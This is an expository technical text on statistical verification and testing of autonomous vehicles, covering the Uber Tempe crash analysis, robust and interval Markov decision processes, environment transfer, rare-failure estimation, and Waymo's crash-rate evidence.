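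A more direct remedy is to count whole approaches instead of frames. If the network misses all five frames in 3 of 200 recorded approaches, the estimate is 1.5%, whatever the reason for the misses. However, this makes the sample much smaller, because the 1,000 frames count as only 200 observations.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

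| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
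| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The car was travelling at almost 45 mph (20 m/s). The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed roughly 42 m to stop. It was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact. A correct prediction up to about two seconds before the impact would have been enough. The software made many predictions in that period, all of which placed her outside the car's path.

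These errors arose partly because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Without that history it could not work out her speed, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It had no such assumption for people away from a crossing, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software might have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

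A confusion matrix of the classifications would have missed most of this. Mistaking a person with a bicycle for a bicycle is harmless if the predicted path is right. The damage came from the changes between classifications, which a Markov chain cannot represent if its errors depend only on the true state. To model these changes, engineers would have to include the tracker's memory in the state. They would also have to measure errors in the predicted path, because the braking decision depended on that path.

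Perception errors were only part of the cause. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to wait one second before braking, to guard against false alarms. It was not designed to brake hard after that if a collision was already unavoidable. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

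Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew the scenario when they revised the software.

The car also had a separate emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The benefit of a second system again depends on how correlated the two systems' errors are. If each system misses an obstacle throughout one approach in 20, both miss it in one approach in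 400 when their misses are independent, but still in one in 20 when the same darkness or glare causes both systems' misses.

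## Allowing for an environment that is only partly known

A measured error rate comes from a limited number of images taken in particular conditions. A proof that treats the rate as exact covers only one environment, and the car may drive in another. Engineers can instead prove an upper limit on the risk that holds for every environment in a set. The proof's value depends on how they choose the set and whether it includes the real street.

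### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Suppose the braking car's network missed the obstacle in 5 of 100 test frames. The estimated miss rate is 5%, but a network with a true rate of 3% or 8% could easily have given the same result. The Clopper-Pearson method turns the count into a range, here about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were at the top of this range, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 5 or fewer misses in 100 frames. If it were at the bottom, there would be the same chance of 5 or more. If engineers repeated the test many times in the same conditions, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

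An interval Markov decision process puts such ranges into a model of step-by-step behaviour. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, such as "15.75 m from the obstacle, brakes off";
- the actions available in each state;
- for each state, action and next state, a lower and an upper limit on the probability of that step.

The model stands for every ordinary Markov decision process whose probabilities respect the limits and add up to 1. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe its analysis as a game. The agent picks the action that helps it most, and an opponent called nature then picks the permitted probabilities that hurt it most. Let V(s) be the chance of success that the agent can guarantee from state s:

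V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted p of Σ p(s') · V(s') ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s'. For the car, V is 1 once it has stopped in time and 0 once it has hit something. If the controller is fixed, there is no choice of action, so the maximum drops out.

The worst-case probabilities are easy to calculate. Each next state first gets its lower limit. The remaining probability goes to the worst state up to its upper limit, then to the second worst, and so on until none is left. Suppose a frame leads to full braking with a probability of 0.85 to 0.98, weak braking with 0.01 to 0.10, and no braking with 0.01 to 0.08. The lower limits add up to 0.87, which leaves 0.13. No braking is the worst outcome, so it gets 0.07 of this and reaches its upper limit of 0.08. Weak braking gets the other 0.06, which brings it to 0.07, and full braking stays at 0.85. Model checkers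 such as PRISM repeat this calculation for every state until the values converge.

The braking car has five frames in which to detect the obstacle. If misses are independent and the rate is exactly 5%, it misses all five about 3 times in 10 million. In the worst case, the rate is 11.3% in every frame, which raises the chance to 0.113⁵, or about 2 in 100,000. Slightly more than doubling the miss rate therefore makes the risk almost 60 times higher.

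### When every state takes its own worst case

Interval models let the probabilities in each state vary within their intervals independently of those in other states. This doesn't affect the result in the braking example, since the highest miss rate is the worst case in all five frames. In other problems it makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose a car drives east along a street and then back west, with one obstacle on each leg, and the engineers don't know where the low sun is. The chance of a crash is 1 in 100 when the car drives into the sun and negligible otherwise. The sun can't be ahead of the car on both legs, so the risk of the round trip is about 1 in 100. An interval model allows the sun to be ahead both times and gives 2 in 100.

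*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) simulates a Mars rover that communicates over unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of successful communication is a known mixture of the channels' reliabilities, but the reliabilities are unknown. After 100,000 recorded runs, an ordinary interval model bounded the best plan's probability of success only between 0 and 0.797. Turning all the model's ranges into constraints on the shared reliabilities narrowed the bounds to 0.488–0.515 with the same data. The gain was smaller on an aircraft benchmark, where the bounds narrowed from 0.670–0.814 to 0.719–0.767.

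Shared unknowns also make the calculation harder. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, and the tightest method Schnitzer and colleagues tried did not finish any of the three rover problems within two hours. The rover result above comes from a looser but still sound approximation, which took about two minutes. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes another approach, which divides the possible values of the shared unknowns into cells and bounds the result in each cell.

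Combining ranges can also expose a wrong model. Suppose engineers assume that the network has the same miss rate in all light, but count 5 misses in 100 frames at noon and 40 in 100 at sunset. The ranges for the miss rate are 1.6% to 11.3% and 30% to 50%, so no single rate fits both, which is strong evidence against the assumption. An interval model with separate ranges for noon and sunset would not reveal this conflict.

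A lower limit of exactly 0 on a probability can change whether an event is certain to happen eventually. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction, and in any second a gap in the traffic appears with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. The car is certain to cross eventually. If the range starts at 0 instead, a gap might never appear. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show that this affects how engineers can check long-run requirements. If every possible step has a lower limit above 0, faster techniques for ordinary Markov decision processes still work. Otherwise the analysis needs techniques designed for games. Small samples easily produce lower limits of 0, because the Clopper-Pearson range starts at 0 for anything that never happened in the data. Engineers can replace the 0 with a tiny positive number if they know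 from another source that gaps do occur.

### Small samples and unfamiliar conditions

If a low sun makes the network miss 40% of frames, the chance of missing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1 in 100, even if the misses are independent. This is more than 500 times the "worst case" of 2 in 100,000. The calculation was correct, but the range of 1.6% to 11.3% described only the test conditions, which did not include a low sun.

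More frames taken in ordinary light would still leave the engineers knowing nothing about the miss rate in low sun. With 5,000 misses in 100,000 frames, the range for the miss rate in ordinary light shrinks to about 4.9% to 5.1%, and the worst-case risk falls to less than 4 in 10 million. Both uncertainties are epistemic, but the extra frames reduce only the one about ordinary light.

If the engineers think of low sun, they can add it to the model. A multi-environment Markov decision process contains a finite list of environments, here "ordinary light" and "low sun". One of them is selected at the start and does not change. The worst case is then 1 in 100, a bound that holds in both environments. The model still omits any condition that nobody listed.

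### Checking an old proof in a new environment

Peper and colleagues developed a method for checking whether a proof from one environment still applies in another. It has three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Engineers divide the states into tiles, place the agent in each tile many times and count its perception errors. Clopper-Pearson ranges for these errors, together with the known controller and physics, give an interval Markov decision process.
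2. **Verification.** PRISM calculates the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that the agent meets its requirement.
3. **Validation.** Engineers collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each tile, how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie inside the old ranges.

The validation step is Bayesian. It first treats all possible error probabilities in a tile as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the new counts. It then draws many random sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, and the share that falls inside the old ranges is the tile's confidence score.

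The result is a nested guarantee, with one probability inside another:

Pr over data [ Pr over runs (the run meets the requirement) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability accounts for chance during a run, and the outer one for the risk that an unlucky sample produced ranges that exclude the true values. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.05, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs succeed. For a new environment, γ replaces α and is the probability that the environment lies outside the model. Keeping the two levels separate helps engineers choose a remedy, because a high β may call for a better controller, while a high γ suggests that the model does not fit the new environment.

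In the first case study, a simulated agent has to get within 2 units of the point (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The study used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from (0, 0) and 84% from (7.5, 7.5). Every simulated run succeeded, so the guarantee held but was loose.

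The guarantee depended heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, it was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with tiles of 0.75, and 99.98% with tiles of 0.5. In the main results, which also used tiles of 0.5, it never exceeded 84%, and Peper and colleagues do not explain the difference.

For validation, the researchers collected four new data sets in the unchanged environment, and these received confidence scores of 0.65 to 0.78. They then added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimates in ten more environments. Success rates fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and all ten environments scored 0. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because the researchers had excluded smaller shifts, which they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model. The model allowed any success rate from 58% to 100%, so even a shift that cut success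 from 100% to 60% would have been too ambiguous to include.

The second case study is Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. With 1,008 tiles and 100 pictures per tile, the guaranteed chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 99.91% from position 0.2 at a speed of 0.07 per step. But the car was only a few steps away, since the goal is at 0.45 and 0.07 is the top speed. The validation data had the same level of noise as the training data, so this study did not test a new environment.

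In both studies, wider ranges made the model more likely to fit new data but lowered the guaranteed chance of success, so an engineer can always improve the fit by accepting a weaker guarantee.

The method's main weakness is how it combines the tiles. The theorem for new environments requires the new probabilities to fit in every tile, but Peper and colleagues report the median score, because a tile with few new data scores badly even if nothing is wrong there. The median can stay high when a minority of tiles fit badly. Suppose engineers divide the 60 m in front of the braking car into 100 tiles, and in a new environment the network behaves as before, except that it misses everything between 15 m and 18 m. The car crashes every time, but the median stays high because the other 95 tiles still fit.

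Even the lowest score would overstate the overall fit. The method updates each tile separately, so the probability that all the tiles fit is the product of their scores. For 20 tiles with a score of 0.7 each, that is less than 1 in 1,000. The system may still be safe when the product is low, because a poor fit is harmless in a tile the agent never enters. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the states that matter most in the proof. Engineers could also build new ranges from the new data and run the model checker again, which would show directly whether the poorly fitting tiles affect safety.

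### Why transfer needs an assumption

All of this requires data from the new environment, because statistics alone cannot limit the risk there without it. The same network misses 5% of frames in ordinary light, and in low sun it might miss 5% or 40%. If every test frame comes from ordinary light, any set of test results is equally likely in both cases, however many frames there are. A method that uses only those results must therefore give the same limit in both cases, and that limit must be at least 40% to be right in both. But the network might also miss every frame in low sun, so the only limit that is always right is 100%.

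*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for physical systems such as power grids. It describes two systems that produce identical data in the original environment, but in a new environment the first stays below a 10% limit on failures and the second exceeds it. Engineers therefore need an assumption that links the two environments. The simplest is what Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift", which means that the data in use follow the same probabilities as the data from the design stage. Engineers who create low-sun images in a simulator also need such an assumption, namely that the network reacts to simulated glare as it does to real glare.

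Zheng, Deng and colleagues use a weaker assumption. Suppose a warning sign, such as a heavily loaded power line, is present in 10% of safe situations and 70% of unsafe ones. If it is present in 22% of all situations in a new environment, then 20% of them are unsafe, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%. This calculation doesn't require observing any failures there. But it assumes that the 10% and the 70% still hold. If the sign is now present in 16% of safe situations, only about 11% of all situations there are unsafe.

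Their method trains a network to find such signs. On a simulated pendulum, it raised false alarms in 13% of safe cases, close to the intended 10%, while an ordinary classifier raised them in 83%. On a power-grid benchmark, the figures were 10% and 100%. But the researchers created the new grid environments by changing only the share of unsafe situations, so the assumption held automatically.

Another possible link between environments is that they are all random draws from the same source. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives the example of a drone that meets different weather every day. The researchers choose a flying policy, then test it on 300 further simulated days. They conclude with 99% confidence that the drone has at least a 71% chance of reaching its target safely on all but 2.7% of days. If even 1.5% of days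 gave it a lower chance, 300 random days would all meet the 71% level only about 1% of the time. The published limit is 2.7% rather than 1.5% because the researchers can only estimate the drone's chances on each day. A million flights on one day would still count as one environment, and tests on 300 days in Oxford would provide little evidence about flying in the Sahara.

Engineers can also assume that the new environment differs from the old one by a limited amount. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to draw a region around a prediction, such as a pedestrian's future path, that will contain the real path with a chosen probability. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman et al., 2026) notes that safety guarantees based on this method no longer hold when the environment changes. It proposes training a generative model to produce data for different environments, and using a robust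 version of conformal prediction to allow for the gap between those data and reality. The approach did well in simulated tests, but engineers still have to justify the assumed size of the gap.

### Priors, sets of probabilities and worst cases

An assumption about low sun can take several forms. Suppose the engineers believe that low sun either leaves the miss rate at 5% or raises it to 40%, and that misses are independent:

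| Treatment | Assumed probability that the rate rises to 40% | Chance of a crash per approach in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian prior | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Set of probabilities | Anywhere from 1% to 30% | Between 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 |
| Worst case | None, since 40% is possible | About 1 in 100 |

The Bayesian treatment produces one number, which engineers can weigh against the cost of, for example, a second sensor. It works best when the prior comes from records. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone operator who derives the probabilities of different weather from historical data and asks how likely a safe flight is on a random day. A worst-case analysis would give only the chance of a safe flight in the worst storm on record. But a prior can also be a guess, and the final number doesn't show whether it was. If there are no data from low sun, lowering the prior from 10%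 to 1% makes the calculated risk ten times lower without any new evidence.

A set of probabilities shows this ignorance explicitly. If the car is acceptable at both ends of the range, the engineers don't need to agree on a prior. If it is acceptable at only one end, they need more evidence. However, a wide set may be too imprecise to show whether the car is acceptable.

Worst-case bounds need no probabilities. They are suitable when an attacker would deliberately choose the worst conditions, or when a harm is so severe that nobody would accept it even once. They are often too strict for ordinary driving. They also depend on a judgement about what is possible. If the engineers had allowed for a miss rate of 100%, the table would show a crash as certain.

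The choice matters less once relevant data arrive. Suppose the engineers test the network on 20 separate drives in low sun, record one frame on each, and find no misses. They learn more about low sun from these 20 frames than from the 100,000 frames in ordinary light. Finding no misses would happen 36% of the time with a miss rate of 5%, but only about 4 times in 100,000 with a rate of 40%. Even if the engineers started with a 30% probability that the rate had risen, that probability would fall to about 4 in 100,000.

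### When the agent has to find out for itself

The car can also learn about its surroundings while it drives. A partially observable Markov decision process describes an agent that cannot see the true state, only observations related to it. The agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each possible true state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation. Suppose the car's belief gives a 1% chance of an obstacle ahead, and the network detects no obstacle in the next frame. The chance falls to about 0.05% if the network misses 5% of obstacles, but only to about 0.4% if it misses 40%. If the sun may be affecting the network, the car therefore needs a joint belief about the obstacle and the miss rate.

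Finding the best policy for such an agent is very hard. With two actions and two observations, an agent has about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. Suilen and colleagues report that the general problem is undecidable without a time limit, so no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. Verifying a given controller is easier. If the model has finitely many states and the controller has finite memory, engineers can combine the two into an ordinary Markov chain and calculate the chance of failure.

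In the fully visible interval models described earlier, the worst-case value is usually the same whether nature fixes its probabilities once or picks new ones at every step. When the state is hidden, the two assumptions can give different values. An agent can gradually learn a miss rate that stays fixed, but if the rate may change in every frame, earlier frames reveal little about the next one. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers often don't state which assumption they make.

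Some actions are useful mainly because of what they reveal. A driver edges forward to see past a parked van, or touches the brakes to find out how slippery the road is. Slowing down also gives the car more useful camera frames. At 12 m/s it needs 9.6 m to stop and moves 0.6 m between frames, so it can have 15 useful frames, compared with five at 15 m/s. If each frame has an independent 40% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all 15 is about 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 for all five. The real benefit would be smaller, because glare tends to last from one frame to the next.

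Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, argue that agents should deliberately seek information when they are unsure of both their state and their own mechanics. Their example is a robot with a loose wheel. When it ends up in an unexpected place, it cannot tell whether it has misjudged its position or has a fault, because working out either requires knowing the other. They propose short diagnostic movements to distinguish the two explanations, and stricter safety limits until the robot has done so.

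In one setting of an experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, hiding some of the sensor readings reduced performance by 19%, and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, far more than the sum of 46%. This case was unusually severe. The combined loss exceeded the sum by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations. Testing each problem separately would usually have given a fair idea of the combined loss, but would occasionally have missed a collapse.

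The signal that triggers the diagnostic movements is less convincing. In theory, it measures how strongly the uncertainty about the state depends on the uncertainty about the dynamics. That dependence is too hard to compute, so Banerjee and Goan add rough measures of the two uncertainties instead. The sum can be high even when the uncertainties are unrelated. One of the measures also uses the number of hidden sensor readings and the length of the delay in the robot's actions. The experimenters knew both values, but a damaged robot might not.

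Seeking information also carries risks, so a verifier has to include diagnostic actions in the model. Testing the brakes is harmless on an empty road but could cause a crash if another car is following closely.

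## Testing and counting failures

When no proof is available, engineers can run the car many times, on roads or in a simulator, and count how often it fails. Even if it never fails in these runs, some doubt remains, and engineers can calculate how much with a short formula.

### The rule of three

Suppose the braking car makes 100 test runs and stops in time on every one. Its failure rate could still be 1%, because a car with that rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row. To find an upper limit, let p be the probability of failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is:

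(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation is good when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the bound is 3%, and a bound of one in a million takes three million clean runs. A car with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing those runs without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the engineers believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. One failure in n runs raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

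### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile driven as a trial. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles, or 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

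The required test distance depends on how safe human drivers are. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which implies a distance of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

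A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. With half the human death rate, a fleet would average 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. After one death, it would need about 465 million miles in total, without a second death, to show the same thing.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its pattern of use stay fixed. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a mailing-list post quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), though he defends the RAND conclusion. A company breaks this assumption when it updates its software or moves into a new city.

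### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has now driven about as far as the RAND calculation required. Its cars covered 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver through June 2026. But they drove those miles on public roads in a working taxi service, so the miles could not have informed the original decision to release the cars.

Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, 82% fewer involving any injury, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The published rates imply these approximate numbers of serious crashes:

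| Area | Million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

The count of 3 could easily have been smaller or larger by chance. By the same logic as the Clopper-Pearson ranges described earlier, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing those limits by 58 and subtracting the results from 1 gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo calculates its intervals for crash rates this way and uses the Clopper-Pearson method for the percentages. The human crash rate adds little statistical uncertainty because it is based on billions of miles.

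The figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none there.

The intervals allow only for chance, so the comparison also depends on how Waymo built the human benchmark. Waymo started with police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where its cars operate. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company knows only how often its own cars crash, so the second rate is the fair comparison.

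Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human benchmark for "any injury" accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo could be undercounting its own serious crashes, because it counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction in that category from 95% to 90%.

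### What outside reviewers accept

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own count of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers read several companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

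This is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient definition of a crash. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Other operators did not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

IIHS found that Waymo vehicles had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but according to Collision Repair Mag, that figure comes from only about 555,000 Waymo miles. At the average human rate in the study, about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

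The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two other limits of the study. Waymo did not drive on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and its cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. The second is a reasonable objection, but it cannot explain much of the difference, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's own data show 82% fewer crashes with an inflated airbag.

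Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this objection. Its rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower than the rate for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% lower than the rate for those from model years 2018 to 2021. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is harder to obtain because nobody has a good count of the miles they drive.

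Quartz relays further criticism from the Los Angeles Times that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are too few for firm conclusions, and that much of the research comes from Waymo or its partners. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, wants credible data on claims, their causes and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

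None of these objections comes close to reversing the main result. The confidence interval for Waymo's rate of serious crashes would include the human rate only if Waymo had overstated the human rate more than sixfold. The evidence is strong that on city streets like those in the data, these cars have been in fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, 271 million miles would involve about 2.8 deaths. That rate includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is a poor benchmark for robotaxis in cities. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference. The count would also depend on what qualifies as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026, another car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite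 lane and died. Waymo's comparison ignores fault, so a death like this would count against Waymo in any city the data cover.

Software changes are the most serious difficulty in predicting future crashes. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which is sensible for measuring the service's past safety. But suppose the newest release has driven 20 million miles without a serious crash. By the rule of three, its rate is below 0.15 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Those miles alone therefore show a reduction of only about 30%. Claiming a larger one requires assuming that the new release drives at least as well as the earlier ones.

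### What a good average hides

The reduction varies even between common kinds of crash. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Crash figures can miss dangers in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves a situation such as a crossing guard waving cars through a red light. Waymo's record would then include about 2,700 such miles. At the average human crash rate, the chance of a serious crash in those miles would be less than one in a thousand. Even if the robotaxi's rate there were a thousand times higher, the record would more likely than not contain no such crash.

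This hardly matters to a city that wants fewer people in hospital, because such a rare situation adds few injuries to the total. It does matter to the people the crossing guard is protecting, and to any city where the situation is more common. If the situation made up one in every 100 miles driven, the same car would be, on average, at least ten times as dangerous as a human driver.

Individual incidents often reveal these weaknesses long before crash rates do. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June 2026 recall after several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The school bus investigation also concerns one specific duty. Both happened while the company's overall figures were excellent.

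### Searching for failures in a simulator

A simulator can produce the crossing guard as often as engineers like. They first have to describe the scenes they want, which they can do in a programming language called Scenic. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on a crash in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal one. A self-driving car was going straight through an intersection when a driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the vehicles from each other.

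The Scenic program places one car somewhere along the lane that goes straight and another along the turning lane. It puts a third car in the blocked lane, up to half a metre off the lane's centre line, and a fourth 5 to 8 m behind the third. Each run draws new positions from these ranges, producing a different version of the crash. Dreossi and colleagues used these variations to find out how much warning an intersection with its own sensors would have to give the car.

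VerifAI, the toolkit that uses these programs, searches for scenes in which the car fails:

1. A sampler chooses the features of a scene, such as positions, colours and speeds.
2. The simulator runs the scene with the real perception software and controller.
3. A monitor scores the run against a temporal-logic formula, for example by the smallest distance to an obstacle.
4. The sampler uses the score to choose the next scene, and tries more scenes like those that nearly failed.

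Searching over a few features is far easier than searching over millions of pixels. In one test, a car had to detect traffic cones and change lanes to avoid a broken-down vehicle. The search varied the vehicle's colour, and when the vehicle was orange, the network missed the cones in front of it. The car changed lanes too late and crashed. VerifAI also records the features of every failure in a table, which engineers can use to look for common causes or create new training images.

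A search like this does not measure how often the car fails. Dreossi and colleagues also tested a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 runs with different starting positions and poles. The 3.8% is not an estimate of its failure rate in use, because the researchers chose the range of poles and used a score to steer the search towards failures.

### Estimating rare failures

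To estimate a failure rate, engineers need a probability for each scene. They can then use statistical model checking, which means running the simulator many times, checking a formula on each run and drawing a statistical conclusion. This technique needs only a simulator that can run the real software, whereas the model checker PRISM calculates with every state of a simplified model.

The number of runs does not depend on how complicated the car is. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance δ of being further off, this many runs are always enough:

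n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18,400 runs for an error of one percentage point and almost two trillion for an error of one in a million.

Engineers who only want to know whether a failure rate is acceptable can often stop testing much earlier. In a sequential test, they compare two hypotheses after every run, such as a failure rate of 1% and one of 2%, and stop once the results are at least 19 times as probable under one as under the other. With these settings, a car that never fails passes after about 290 runs, while one that fails half the time is rejected after about ten.

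Importance sampling makes very rare failures affordable. As calculated earlier, the braking car crashes in about 3 in 10 million approaches if the network misses each of the five frames independently at a rate of 5%. Engineers would need some 320 million ordinary simulations to see 100 such crashes. Instead, they can raise the miss rate in the simulator to 50%, so that one run in 32 ends in a crash. Five misses are now more likely than they should be, by a factor of 10 for each frame, so every crash counts as only (0.05/0.5)⁵ = 1/100,000 of a crash. In 3,200 runs they can expect about 100 crashes, and the estimate is:

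100 × (1/100,000) / 3,200 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

This is the right answer, with a typical error of about 10%, from a hundred-thousandth of the work.

Importance sampling can also go wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the brakes fail completely in one approach in a million, and the engineers leave that probability unchanged. Their 3,200 runs will almost certainly include no brake failure, so the engineers will again report a risk of about 3 in 10 million, with the same small error, although the true risk is four times higher. The method also cannot correct the probabilities it starts from. If glare makes the misses occur together, the real risk may be one in 60, and the estimate will be far too low despite its small reported error.

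### From the simulator to a test track

Even with the right probabilities, a simulated car may behave differently from a real one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic and VerifAI to choose tests in simulation, then ran them with a real self-driving car at a test site in California. Of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

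This is a good result for choosing tests, because track time is expensive and most of the selected failures were real. It is less encouraging for relying on simulated passes, because about one in 15 safe simulations was followed by an unsafe run on the track, a far higher rate than those that matter on public roads. The samples were probably small too. The smallest counts that fit the percentages are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15, and 5 out of 8 is compatible with any true rate from about 24% to 91%.

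### Coverage

Engineers also need to decide when they have tested enough. For ordinary software they often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. Neuron coverage applies the idea to networks by counting the neurons that at least one test activates. It is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. In the two-neuron example used earlier to explain bounds, the single input x = 0.7 activates both neurons, which gives full coverage even though no input below 0.5 has been tested. Zheng and colleagues note that neuron coverage correlates only weakly with finding defects. They prefer to measure coverage of situations, meaning the objects, positions, movements, interactions and conditions that the tests have included.

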